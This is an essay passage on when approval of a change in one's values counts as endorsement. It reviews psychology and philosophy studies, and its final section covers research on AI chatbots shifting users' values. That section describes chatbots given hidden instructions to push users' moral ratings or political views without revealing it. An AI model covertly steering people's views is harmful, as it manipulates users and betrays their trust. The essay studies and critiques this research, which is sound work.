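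People miss swaps even more often in some settings. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) found in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* that, during a Swedish election campaign, people detected no more than 22% of the changes to their answers on issues that divided the two main coalitions. Missed swaps also affect memory. In *Self-delivered misinformation* (2017), when people who had missed a swap later tried to report their original answer, 68% of the answers had moved towards the false version. People gave a different answer on only 19% of the unaltered statements.

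In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) tested the effect in Argentina and found no change in how people intended to vote, unlike in Sweden. People were also less confident of swapped answers than of their real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the swap. Rieznik and colleagues think that people detect the swap unconsciously, which would fit the finding that old ideas about science survive alongside new ones. The lower confidence could also mean only that people miss swaps mostly on questions where they were already unsure.

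Most people have no settled opinion on who should run Swedish schools, and few would give up their religion because a tablet showed them the wrong answer. These experiments are best read as evidence about small changes that nobody points out. They don't show what happens when a change is large and lasts for decades.

### Fifty years after Bennington

Bennington College in Vermont opened in 1932 as a women's college with a progressive faculty. Many of its students came from wealthy, conservative families. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb, who taught there, followed their politics through the late 1930s. In the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students preferred the Republican, Alf Landon, to Franklin Roosevelt, compared with about 15% of third- and fourth-year students.

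Newcomb traced many of the women again around 1960. About 60% had favoured the Democrat John F. Kennedy in 1960, far more than expected for women of their age, income and background. He surveyed them once more in 1984, with Duane Alwin and Ronald Cohen, and roughly three quarters preferred Walter Mondale, the Democrat who lost 49 states to Ronald Reagan.

Defenders of later approval need this sort of evidence. Most of the women still held the outlook they had acquired at the college half a century earlier, although they had left and its teachers no longer had any influence over them. Their politics were not a temporary effect of being there.

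But Newcomb found that in those years the women tended to marry men and choose friends who shared their politics, and that those who became conservative again tended to have conservative husbands and friends. The women may have chosen this company because the values were already their own, or the company may have kept the values in place, as their parents' company would have kept the old ones. Both are probably true, and the survey can't separate them. Adults' politics are also stable in general. Strandberg and colleagues cite a study by Sears and Funk in which party loyalty held steady over almost four decades, so a woman's values could last for fifty years mainly because she acquired them at twenty.

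A woman could also prefer Mondale without approving of what Bennington did. She might vote for Democrats all her life and think she would have done so wherever she had studied. Ross's theory suggests that many people would think this. Similarly, when the political scientist Gregory Markus asked Americans in 1982 to recall political attitudes they had reported in 1973, their recollections generally matched their 1982 attitudes better than their 1973 ones.

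### People who left new religions

Former members of new religious movements are less likely to overlook that their views changed, because they left at a definite time. They also changed twice, when they joined and when they left. In the 1970s and 1980s, when many American parents feared that cults had brainwashed their children, sociologists began asking former members what they thought of the experience.

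Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had voluntarily left the Unification Church, the Hare Krishna movement or the Children of God. In results he published in 1984, about two thirds said they felt wiser for the experience, and only 9% said the group had duped or brainwashed them. Those who felt wiser were glad to have had the experience, even though they had given up the group's values.

Other former members judged their past far more harshly, and much of the difference was associated with how they had left and whom they met afterward. Some families hired deprogrammers, who held a member, often by force, and argued against the group until the member gave in. Trudy Solomon surveyed 100 former members of the Unification Church for a study published in 1981. Those who had more contact with the anti-cult movement, including deprogrammers, were more likely to attribute their membership to brainwashing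 or mind control.

In 1986, James Lewis compared former group members who had left in three different ways. Those who had left on their own were the least likely to say that their group had deceived or brainwashed them. Those who had voluntary exit counselling were more likely to say so, and those whom deprogrammers had forced out were the most likely.

The deprogrammers may have supplied the story, since they had one to offer and a frightened person who had just lost their friends and their faith would have needed an explanation. But the former members who were counselled may already have differed from those who were not. Parents may have been readier to hire a deprogrammer for a child who was in deeper trouble, and people whose groups had treated them badly had more reason to seek out the anti-cult movement. Counselling might also have helped some of them recognise real deception that others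 never noticed. Nobody had a full list of former members to sample at random, and none of these studies recorded what people thought before they joined.

A former member's anger is open to the same doubt as a current member's gratitude. If Elsa's sister hires a deprogrammer and Elsa later says the cult stole three years of her life, we can't assume this is what the real Elsa thinks merely because it is her most recent view. Wright's interviews are more useful, since people who leave unaided have usually heard less from either side about what to think. But they still have to explain to friends and employers where they have been, and this may shape their accounts.

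### A patient whom doctors could ask in both states

A convert can't briefly become an unbeliever again to compare the two views. But in one unusual medical case, doctors could move a man between two states and choose which one he was in when they asked what he wanted. The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his colleagues described the case in a Dutch medical journal in 2004. The patient, a 62-year-old with severe Parkinson's disease, had been given deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes send electrical pulses to a part of the brain that helps control movement.

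The stimulation let him move well but made him manic. He had grand ideas about himself, behaved chaotically and ran up serious debts, and medication didn't help. When the doctors adjusted the stimulation, the mania disappeared, but he could no longer get out of bed. He could therefore either live bedridden in a nursing home with a clear mind, or be mobile but manic in a psychiatric hospital.

His doctors judged him unable to make this decision while he was manic, so they turned the stimulation off before asking him. He chose to have it on, and they committed him to a psychiatric hospital, as he wished.

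Whether anyone could treat his answer as a decision thus depended on the device. If the doctors had asked him only while he was manic, they would have learned little from his satisfaction, because the stimulation could have produced it. His choice carries weight because he made it when he wasn't manic, knowing from experience what mania had done to him. This is prospective endorsement by someone who has already lived through the change, which a first-time parent can't give.

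This is still a limited endorsement. He was choosing the less terrible of two lives, and may have accepted the mania so that he could walk, without approving of anything he valued while manic. He also had to recall the manic periods when he was no longer manic, and his memory of them could be as unreliable as a student's memory of an old opinion.

### When people endorse, disown or fail to notice

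The Bennington women kept their new values and the company of people who shared them. Wright's former members disowned their old beliefs but not the years they spent holding them, while many of the people deprogrammers had forced out disowned both. Laboratory participants did not notice most of the change in their views. These cases differ partly in whether something marked the change. People who join or leave a religion have a before and an after to compare, which people whose answers move two points on a scale lack.

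A person who hasn't noticed a change can't have approved of it. A student who now thinks spanking doesn't work, and believes she always thought so, endorses her belief but has no opinion about having changed. Ullmann-Margalit's drifters are often in this position. If Finley's taste had shifted over five years instead of a few weeks, Finley might sincerely claim to have always been a jazz person, and a survey would record that answer as contentment.

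### What would make later approval more informative

The obvious remedy is a dated record of the earlier view, made before the influence began. If a cult asked Elsa in her first week to write about how empty her life had been, that record would be misleading even though it was dated.

A record can also sway the person who reads it. In the television experiment by Hessler and colleagues, an experimenter told some students what they had originally said before asking for their current belief. These students reported an average change of 1.7 points, compared with 2.5 and 2.7 in the other two groups. They may have wanted to look consistent in front of the experimenter, or may have taken their old answer as a reason to think again. Wolfe, Williams and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of past beliefs influences current beliefs*, also found that students' current beliefs were closer to their old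 ones when they confirmed what they had believed several weeks earlier.

The order of questions therefore matters. To find out whether Daniel endorses his change, an interviewer could first ask what he thinks of jazz now, then what he remembers thinking, and only then show him what he wrote at the time. The gap between his memory and the record shows how accurately he had compared his old and new views. If he is still glad of the change after seeing the record, his approval rests on a more accurate view of it. It would be best to write down his first answer before asking for reasons, since giving reasons can itself change what people think.

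Whoever keeps the record has to be trustworthy, because people are poor at spotting a false one. In a second experiment, Wolfe and colleagues told some students that they had originally held the opposite view on gun control, and 80% confirmed it. A poster on this research, *Information about Past Beliefs Influences Current Beliefs* by Hart, Russell and colleagues (2022), reports that students confirmed 82% of false beliefs and 91% of true ones. Unlike in Strandberg's experiments, the false information didn't change what the students currently believed. Strandberg's Swedish participants thought they were looking at answers they had given minutes before, which may be harder to set aside than an answer from weeks ago.

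Knowing that one's views have changed may also encourage further reading on the subject. In Denison's experiment, students who recalled their old beliefs more accurately were more likely to read more articles about gun control, though not about other subjects. This is only a correlation, and curious people may simply remember their opinions better. But someone who knows that an article changed their mind last month has a reason to look at the other side that they would lack if they thought they had always been right.

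A number on a scale records very little of an old value. In his document, the young Russian wrote what should happen to his land, but not what he had seen in the villages or what he thought a landowner owed to the people who worked for him. His older self would need to read about both.

The influence of a person's friends is harder to correct for. Researchers could ask former members of a movement about their old views soon after they leave and again some years later, when they have different friends. They could also compare those who met the movement's critics with those who didn't. An answer that stays the same is better evidence than one that changes with the audience. Elsa might pass all these checks. She could read her old diary, remember the evenings with her sister exactly as she described them there, and still think they were a waste of time.

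## Whether the size or the direction of a change matters

Elsa might remember her old life accurately and still be glad to have left it. Her sister could object that the woman who wrote the diary no longer exists, and that the woman who replaced her is the one approving of the change. If that is right, some changes are too big for anyone to endorse. Or her sister could object that Elsa has changed for the worse, and that nobody would doubt her approval if the cult had made her kinder. If this second objection is right, a change counts as endorsed only if the new values are better.

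### How much of a person has to be left

In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit made his idea of successive selves more exact. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as memories and intentions, between an earlier and a later self. It comes in degrees because there can be many or few links. Parfit called two selves strongly connected if they share at least half as many links as nearly everyone keeps from one day to the next. He chose half because he thought nobody could say precisely how many links are enough.

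Suppose a woman keeps 97% of her links each year and never regains the ones she loses. After $n$ years she still has $0.97^n$ of the original links, which falls just below half after 23 years. At 50 she is strongly connected to herself at 30 but not to herself at 25, although the woman of 30 was strongly connected to the woman of 25. Identity can't work like this, because if A is the same person as B, and B is the same person as C, then A is the same person as C. Parfit therefore distinguished connectedness from *continuity*, which needs only an overlapping chain of strong connections. Continuity can join a woman of 90 to a girl of 5 even if hardly any direct links remain.

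On this account nothing special happens in the twenty-third year, so a limit set there would be arbitrary. It would be more natural to treat one self's approval as weaker evidence about the other the fewer connections they share. But a woman of 50 shares very little with herself at nine, so a limit strict enough to exclude Elsa's change might also exclude growing up.

Values are also only some of the links. Elsa presumably still has her memories, her sense of humour and her fear of heights, and she would keep them even if the cult reversed everything she cared about. Her sister can say that nobody is left only if she claims that values count for more than the other links.

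### Losing a conscience and losing a memory

Most people seem to agree with her that they count for more. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, who has a partial brain transplant. Each participant read one version of the story and rated the statement that the recipient is still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree), with 4 as neutral.

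| What Jim lost | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.3 |
| The ability to recognise objects | 2.7 |
| Memories of his own life | 3.7 |
| His desires | 3.7 |
| His moral conscience | 4.8 |

In another of their studies, 209 people imagined pills that each permanently remove a single trait, and rated how much each pill would change a person, from 0% to 100%. Moral traits averaged 61%, personality traits 52% and memories 39%. Religious piety scored 52%, the lowest of the moral traits. This suggests people see a priest's loss of faith as a big change, but a smaller one than a loss of empathy (64%). FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a successful repeat of the research in 2025.

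Even when Jim had lost his entire conscience, though, participants on average leaned only slightly past neutral (4.8) towards saying that he was no longer Jim. Few conversions do that to a person. The cult changed what Elsa loves, but she may care about other people as much as she ever did.

Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom also object that these studies confuse identity with similarity. If Jim loses his conscience, his friends may say that he is a different person, but he still owes his debts and his passport is still valid. To test this objection, *The moral self and moral duties* (Everett, Skorburg and Savulescu, 2020) asked 290 people to imagine that a mad scientist had swapped the brains of a stranger and someone close to them, and to say which patient they had a duty to save. When both patients had lost their consciences, 40% of participants said that neither was really the person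 they loved, compared with 18% when nothing psychological had changed. Everett and colleagues conclude that people are responding to something like identity and not just similarity. But the patients without a conscience had also stopped caring about the people they once cared about. Someone might feel less duty towards a husband who no longer loves them without thinking that he no longer exists.

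The experiments give some support to the idea that a change in values alters a person more deeply than other changes do, but very little to the idea that the original person no longer exists afterward.

### How far people move without expecting to

Any limit on size also has to allow for how much people ordinarily change. Researchers have rarely followed the same people's values for decades, so much of the evidence comes from what people report. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults aged 18 to 68 to rate the importance of ten basic values, such as security and success. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and others as they expected to ten years later.

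The researchers compared, for example, how much 30-year-olds expected to change by 40 with how much 40-year-olds said they had changed since 30. At every age people reported more change than people ten years younger expected, so people seem to underestimate how much they will change. Older participants reported and predicted less change than younger ones, but the gap remained among those over 50.

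The 40-year-olds might have been exaggerating. Quoidbach and colleagues could check this for personality against another survey that had tested the same people twice, about ten years apart. Their statistic, which would equal 1 if nobody had changed, was 0.52 for the people tested twice, 0.51 for remembered changes, and 0.65 for predicted changes. So people remembered about the right amount of change but predicted too little. The researchers had no such check for values. Jarrett (2013), in *"The end of history illusion" illusion*, adds that someone can expect to change without knowing in which direction. If you might become more or less concerned with security, your best single guess is your present rating, even if you are sure it won't stay there.

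*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. The students' ratings of their values changed more than they had predicted and more than they later remembered. Some of this change is probably noise, because people answer the same questionnaire slightly differently each time, whereas a prediction made in the same sitting as the current rating stays close to it.

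The students were worst at foreseeing changes for the worse. On one personality test with a scale of 0 to 100, those whose scores fell had dropped by about 12 points on average, after predicting a rise of about 4. For values too, students whose ratings fell made bigger mistakes than students whose ratings rose. (Molouki and colleagues counted higher ratings as improvements because a separate group had said they would be pleased by nearly all such increases.)

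All this weakens prospective endorsement. A person who says beforehand that they are happy to change is probably imagining a smaller and more flattering change than the one they will go through.

### Five small steps

A person's values can also change a great deal in small steps without anyone asking the person to approve of the total change. Suppose an estate agent's willingness to deceive clients is measured on a scale where 0 means never and 10 means whenever it pays. At each point, he approves of moving up to 2 points in either direction, but no further. At 0 he approves of moving to 2, because he thinks everyone leaves out the odd detail. At 2 he approves of moving to 4. Five approved steps take him to 10, although at 0 he would have rejected even a move to 4.

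*Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a scenario in which someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He would still be almost entirely peaceful and could give the money to charity, so he accepts. He might be willing to take five pills and then stop. But after five pills he has only 95% of his original pacifism, and dropping to 90% seems fine to him. If he is comfortable at each stage with becoming another 5% more murderous, he eventually goes on a killing spree.

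Approval resembles strong connectedness here, because it holds between neighbours without holding between the ends of the chain. There are at least three ways to decide whose approval a change needs. We could require each self to approve of the next one, which is stepwise endorsement. We could require only the first and last selves to approve of the overall change. Or we could require every self along the way to approve of every other. If $v_0, v_1, \dots, v_n$ are the agent's positions over time, these conditions are

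$$\text{neighbours: } |v_{i+1}-v_i|\le 2 \text{ for every } i,$$

$$\text{first and last: } |v_n-v_0|\le 2,$$

$$\text{all: } |v_i-v_j|\le 2 \text{ for every } i \text{ and } j.$$

They give different answers about three possible lives:

| Path | Neighbours approve | First and last approve | All approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | Yes | No | No |
| 0, 9, 2 | No | Yes | No |
| 0, 1, 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

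If only neighbouring selves have to approve, a person's values can end up anywhere, provided they change slowly. If only the first and last selves have to approve, what happened in between doesn't matter, so the agent in the middle row passes even if a corrupt boss pushed him to 9 and he stayed there for ten years. If all his selves have to approve, he can never move more than 2 points in his whole life.

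All of these conditions also depend only on how far a value moves. Jane's love of music could rise from 0 to 10 in the same five steps as the agent's dishonesty, and each condition would then have to stop both of them at 2 or let both continue. Most people would want to treat the two cases differently, so the number and size of the steps can't be all that matters.

One repair is to let each self look further ahead. Suppose the agent knows how his later selves will choose, always moves exactly 2 points at a time, and approves of a step only if he will finally stop within 2 points of where he is now. At 8 he would go on to 10. At 6 he would refuse to move, because a step to 8 would lead to 10, which is 4 points away. At 4 he would accept a step to 6, because he would stop there, and at 2 he would therefore refuse to step to 4. So at 0 he can move to 2, because he will stop there.

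The repair is fragile because it depends on where the scale ends. If the scale ended at 8, the same reasoning would make him refuse the first step. The repair also requires people to predict their later values well, which Molouki's students could not do even a few months ahead.

The LessWrong essay recommends a fence instead. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills, or give a friend his most valuable possessions to destroy if he takes a sixth. This protects the original Gandhi's wishes while letting him keep the first five million dollars. But the Gandhi at 95% would prefer a fence at 90%, and he could ask why the older fence should bind him. Parfit's Russian tried to build the same kind of fence with his document, and his older self had the same complaint.

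### The dictator's son

If the size of the change doesn't distinguish Jane from the estate agent, perhaps the difference is that she is getting better and he is getting worse. The philosopher Susan Wolf's example of JoJo best supports this view. JoJo's father is a sadistic dictator who adores him and keeps him at his side. JoJo takes his father as a role model, and when he grows up he too has people imprisoned, tortured or killed on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he wholeheartedly answers yes.

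Wolf was writing about moral responsibility, and argued that JoJo isn't responsible for what he does. According to Sider's *Wolf on Freedom*, her reason is that he lacks *sanity* in a special sense, the ability to know what he is doing and whether it is right or wrong. His lack of control over his upbringing isn't the reason, because nobody has that control, and anyone who steps back to examine their parents' values does so as a person those parents shaped. Wolf thinks slave owners in the 1850s, whose society encouraged them to think slavery acceptable, also partly lacked sanity in this sense.

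Her argument also applies to endorsement, because JoJo meets most of the other standards for it. His values formed gradually, and nobody drugged him or operated on him. He probably approved of each stage, he approves of the result, and no earlier self objected. He copied a parent he loved, which is also how many kind people became kind. If his approval still seems to count for less than theirs, the obvious explanation is that he learned to value cruelty.

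Someone who thinks only the process matters could reply that JoJo never met anyone who disagreed with his father. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, report that their students accepted Wolf's verdict only after a lot of coaching, in which they had to picture JoJo on an island with no outside contact. Isolation does seem to matter, but it can't explain the whole difference. If a girl grew up on an equally remote island among gentle people and never heard cruelty defended, few of us would say that her kindness wasn't her own.

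Faraci and Shoemaker also asked students to rate how much JoJo was to blame, on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.8 for a dictator whose childhood wasn't described and 4.77 for JoJo, whose father raised him in isolation. The upbringing made the students more lenient, but on average they still thought JoJo was more than somewhat blameworthy. They apparently regarded his values as largely his own, though people can blame someone for acting on a value without accepting that he acquired it in a good way.

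The more serious objection to Wolf is that her view lets other people decide what counts as growth. JoJo thinks he has understood something about power that gentle people are too timid to see. If we discount his approval because he is wrong, we can discount anyone's approval once we decide they are wrong. Soviet psychiatrists treated some dissidents' wish to reform society as a symptom of mental illness, and would have said that these dissidents had lost touch with what was right.

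Wolf can answer that her condition depends on the truth about right and wrong, not on what psychiatrists or majorities believe about it, so the dissidents were sane whatever their doctors wrote. This is a good answer, but it has the same weakness as Callard's rule that nobody can aspire to a bad value, since people can apply either one only by relying on their own beliefs about what is good. This weakness does little harm in JoJo's case, because almost everyone who might judge him agrees about torture, but it does much more when a daughter joins a convent or a son stops eating meat.

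### What onlookers see

Psychologists have studied how people make such judgements about others. They usually start with Phineas Gage, a mild-mannered railway worker. In 1848 an iron rod went through his skull, and he reportedly became so impulsive and foul-tempered that people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage".

The philosopher Kevin Tobia (2015) wrote two versions of the story in which the man changes by a similar amount, for the worse in one and for the better in the other. Participants then sided with either Art, who thinks that the man after the accident is still Phineas, or Bart, who disagrees. In *Personal Identity, Direction of Change, and Neuroethics*, Tobia reports that both the size of a change and whether it is a deterioration affect whether people see the same person.

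Improvements can still seem like large changes. The conference abstract *Investigating the Moral Self* describes research by Jesse Prinz and Shaun Nichols in which moral changes in either direction disrupted identity more than memory loss did. In the pill study, removing someone's psychopathy scored 74%, higher than removing their empathy.

Tobia also reversed the story of Parfit's Russian. In LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity*, he describes giving participants either the original, which he calls the deterioration case, or an "improvement" case in which the young heir starts out with anti-socialist ideals. These labels depend on a value judgment, since a reader who thinks it foolish to give away an estate would swap them.

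The same difficulty affects what people call someone's *true self*, the most essential part of who they are. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) found that observers were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they thought morally good than in behaviour they thought bad. People tend to think a neglectful father's real self has come out when he becomes devoted, but are more inclined to think something has covered it up when a devoted father becomes neglectful. Observers' own moral values also influenced what they took the true self to be.

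In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated the first two studies with 803 Americans. The preference for good changes was still clear but smaller, falling from 0.39 to 0.20 on a 0-to-1 measure of effect size when participants had to choose between the true self, a surface self and neither. The effect of politics was much larger than before, at 0.35 compared with 0.04. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see the true self in a change towards liberal values, and less likely to see it in a change towards conservative ones.

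People can also disagree about which part of someone shows who they really are. The Oxford Uehiro Centre describes Joshua Knobe's discussion of a man called Pierpont, who was attracted to men but belonged to a church that had taught him this was wrong. Members of the public tended to think that his desires showed who he really was. Most philosophers have thought that a person's deeply held values show this, which for Pierpont would mean the values that condemned those desires.

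These findings make an onlooker's verdict poor evidence that a change was someone's own. Suppose a student comes home from college a conservative. Her liberal mother blames her friends' influence, while her conservative uncle says she has finally found herself. If both know the same facts about her reading, her friends and her doubts, their verdicts mostly reflect their own politics. When Elsa's sister says "this isn't you", she may be right, but she would probably also say it if Elsa had adopted, after careful thought, a religion the sister disliked. The participants in the moral graph experiment who voted on which values were wiser were also onlookers.

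Wolf may still be right about JoJo, since biased people can correctly judge that torture is evil. But the bias means that agreement among onlookers is convincing only when they don't already share the values in question. If the student's mother, who dislikes her new politics, still says that her daughter worked them out for herself, her judgment is stronger evidence than the uncle's.

Asking the person who changed doesn't avoid the bias. In The Brains Blog's *Neuroethics Symposium* on Tobia's work, Jennifer Rowe raises the possibility that people would be more willing to see Gage as the same man if he consciously embraced his new character. But a person looking back on an earlier self is also, in a way, judging from the outside. If the student says that her conservatism was there all along, underneath what her mother taught her, she may have discovered something about herself, but she may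 also be doing what her uncle does and calling the values she now approves of the real ones.

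## What conversations with AI have been found to do to people's values

Researchers have a better chance than usual of finding out whether an AI's influence on someone is more like teaching or more like manipulation. They can read the transcript of the conversation, and they can have a chatbot with the same instructions talk to hundreds of other people. When a student comes home from college with new politics, her family can only guess what her friends said to her.

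Teachers and manipulators can both change people a lot, so the size of a change doesn't show whether it counts as endorsed. It helps more to know what the direction of the change depended on. A biology teacher argues for evolution because of the evidence, whatever her pupils already think, while a manipulator argues for whatever suits him. It also helps to know what people think once they know everything about how they were influenced. A pupil who sees the teacher's lesson plan will normally go on believing in evolution, but a man who learns that his new friend works for a timeshare company may lose interest in the timeshare. Experiments with AI have revealed a good deal about direction, but researchers have hardly begun to ask people what they think after full disclosure.

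### A chatbot with instructions to shift moral ratings

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Yue Teng and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate eight small wrongs from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scenario, a judge takes on a criminal case although he is friends with the defendant, and in another, a player passes the ball only to his close friends. Participants rated each scenario, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and then rated the scenario again. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the participant's rating. In the other four, it chatted about something neutral, such as whether the participant preferred dogs or cats.

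If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot tried to lower it, and if it was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it. At exactly 5, it picked a direction at random. Its hidden instructions were to do this by choosing what to bring up. It stressed considerations such as foreseeable harm and irreversible consequences to make someone stricter, and motives and situational pressure to make someone more lenient. It was also instructed to stay respectful, ask questions and never reveal which way it was pushing.

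| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Pushed towards leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chat (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Which side the chatbot argued depended on which side of 5 the participant had started on, not on whether the judge had acted wrongly. On Klenk's account, for example, it was therefore manipulating people even if everything it told them was true. Any one of these conversations could still pass for an ethics lesson, since the considerations were relevant and the participants had to think about them.

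The evidence that the chatbot changed people's ratings is weaker than the table suggests. It nearly always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way on their own, as the students' answers about spanking did. This drift could be missed in the average for the neutral chats, because falls in high ratings and rises in low ones cancel out. Teng and colleagues therefore split the neutral-chat scenarios into those with high and low first ratings. Ratings in neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, but the ratings the chatbot had targeted did, so the immediate effect is probably not just drift.

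The chatbot's effect is less clear two weeks later, because by then the high ratings in the neutral condition had fallen too. The check compares the two-week rating only with the second rating, not the first, so it doesn't show how much of the lasting fall the chatbot caused. The neutral chats also weren't about the scenarios, so the study can't rule out that five minutes of balanced discussion about the judge would have moderated people's ratings just as much.

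The paper also reports that the effect grew over the two weeks, but this seems to be a mistake. It measures the effect with Cohen's $d$, which expresses a change in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary. When a study compares the same $n$ people under two conditions, the usual version of $d$ follows from the test statistic $t$:

$$d = \frac{t}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

For the overall shift in the chatbot's direction, the paper reports a $d$ of 0.18 just after the conversation and 0.41 two weeks later. But its $t$ values, 3.51 with 51 people and 2.08 with 45, imply a $d$ of 0.49 and 0.31. The effect therefore looks smaller at two weeks, not larger. The printed numbers appear to be the standard deviations of people's changes, possibly copied from the wrong column. The separate figures for strictness and leniency seem to contain the same error. Correcting it changes their range from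 0.7 to 2.3 to about 0.5 to 0.8, with no clear growth over time. These effects are still sizeable for a five-minute conversation.

Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, because they rated the persuasive and neutral chatbots as equally likeable and equally convincing. This is weak evidence, because someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to change their mind without finding it more convincing than the neutral one. The researchers don't seem to have asked participants whether they had noticed.

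It is also doubtful that the chatbot changed anyone's values rather than just their verdicts on particular cases. A participant could come to see the judge's conduct as less serious and still care just as much about fairness. Participants' views of how much punishment people deserved, which the chatbot didn't target, showed no consistent lasting change. The paper doesn't mention debriefing participants or asking whether they stood by their new ratings once they knew what the chatbot had been doing.

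### A chatbot with instructions to take no side

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, tested a chatbot that wasn't trying to persuade anyone. They had 200 American adults advise strangers on three real dilemmas. One stranger had to choose between a better job in another city and staying where his partner was happy. Another had signed a lease two hours away from a family that relied on him to pay rent and to care for a younger sibling. After writing each piece of advice, participants filled in part of a standard questionnaire on Schwartz's values.

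The first and third dilemmas involved no AI. For the second, 150 participants discussed the problem with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, and the other 50 read a fixed AI-written summary of the considerations. The chatbots had instructions to act as a "thinking partner" and not to advocate values or make recommendations.

The main measure compares values that serve a person's own interests with values that concern other people and the social order. On the first side are openness to change (OC) and self-enhancement (SE), which covers achievement and power. On the second are conservation (CO), which covers security and tradition, and self-transcendence (ST), which is concern for others. Each score is relative to the person's average across all the values, and the weights match the number of questions about each group:

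$$\text{personal focus} = \frac{4\,\text{OC} + 3\,\text{SE}}{7} - \frac{5\,\text{CO} + 5\,\text{ST}}{10}.$$

People who talked to a chatbot moved towards personal focus more than people who read the summary, by 0.31 to 0.43 points (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). All three chatbots had much the same effect. Most of the shift came from a rise in self-enhancement, while people's unadjusted ratings of concern for others hardly fell. By the third dilemma, the differences from the reading group had almost disappeared.

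Nobody had asked the chatbots to push in this direction. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the chatbots reflect the individualism of Western societies, whose values earlier studies have found in chatbots' answers. But the summary only restated the dilemma, and the people who chatted spent about four minutes longer on the task. A simpler explanation may be that thinking longer about a stranger's job offer makes people care more about the stranger's career. Comparing a chatbot conversation with a human one, or with four more minutes of thinking alone, would help decide between these explanations.

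This influence is hard to classify as teaching or manipulation, because nobody intended the shift and there was no lesson for participants to learn. A friend who talks mostly about salaries might have the same effect on someone for an afternoon. How much participants liked or trusted a chatbot didn't predict whose values shifted.

Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the study was about shifts in values and let them withdraw their data. Leaving their data in doesn't show that participants stood by their answers, and the paper reports no question asking whether they did.

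### Why one shift could last and the other fade

In Teng's Hong Kong study, the ratings were still different after two weeks, while the shift in Rahman's American study faded within a single session. Both results can be right, because the studies measured different things. Teng's participants rated the same eight scenarios each time. Someone who had worked out why the judge's friendship mattered less than she thought could remember that conclusion, or just her rating. Rahman's participants answered new questions after a new dilemma, so they had no earlier verdict to repeat. Certain values had been prominent while they were thinking about one problem, and that prominence faded.

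The chatbots also differed in their aims, as one spent five minutes pressing towards a particular answer and the others had no target. Other interventions aimed at a particular change have also had lasting effects. In *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), a study of about 400 people, a reflective conversation with an AI system raised participants' intellectual humility, roughly their readiness to accept that they might be wrong. The effect was about 0.4 standard deviations and was just as large 14 days later. Rahman and colleagues mention an older 30-minute exercise, without AI, that still affected people's values after four weeks.

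A conversation that left people humbler and a chatbot that secretly adjusted their moral ratings both seem to have had effects that lasted two weeks. Few people would object to the first but many would object to the second, so whether a change lasts two weeks is a poor way to tell teaching from manipulation.

### Arguing openly and arguing by stealth

Most research on AI persuasion concerns political opinions and factual beliefs, which are narrower than values. It is still useful here because the studies are much larger and some compare open with hidden influence.

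Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue with some users about universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It argued against the user's initial position, but only when the subject could come up naturally. Other users kept an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

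Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. These effects correspond to shifts of roughly 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

The hidden campaign mostly failed to reach people. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users it was supposed to persuade never encountered the topic. Even those it did reach shifted by only about 0.07 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark persuades much less than a sustained argument. Unlike Teng and colleagues, Velez and colleagues asked users whether the chatbot seemed to be trying to persuade them. Users with the modified version were slightly more likely to say yes, and they were also less willing to recommend the chatbot.

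This is reassuring about one kind of covert influence, where a company slips a single opinion into ordinary chats. It is less reassuring about Finley, whose recommender system could fill the screen with jazz every evening. A chatbot that leaned the same way on every moral question would also have far more chances to influence people than one that pushed an opinion only when someone mentioned welfare payments.

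The open conversations look more like teaching, since people knew the chatbot was arguing and they could answer back. They also seem to work largely by giving information. According to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), chatbots instructed to use information changed attitudes more than chatbots using other strategies. In one of its studies, how much people said they had learned correlated strongly with how far their attitudes moved (0.85), but was unrelated to whether they then took action, such as signing a petition.

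But people can feel they have learned something after hearing only one side. In Velez's study, the open conversation moved supporters of basic income against it by 0.42 standard deviations and opponents towards it by 0.22. Each group may have learned something true, because there are real considerations on both sides of basic income, unlike a physics question with one right answer. The groups still moved in opposite directions because of where they started, as Teng's participants did.

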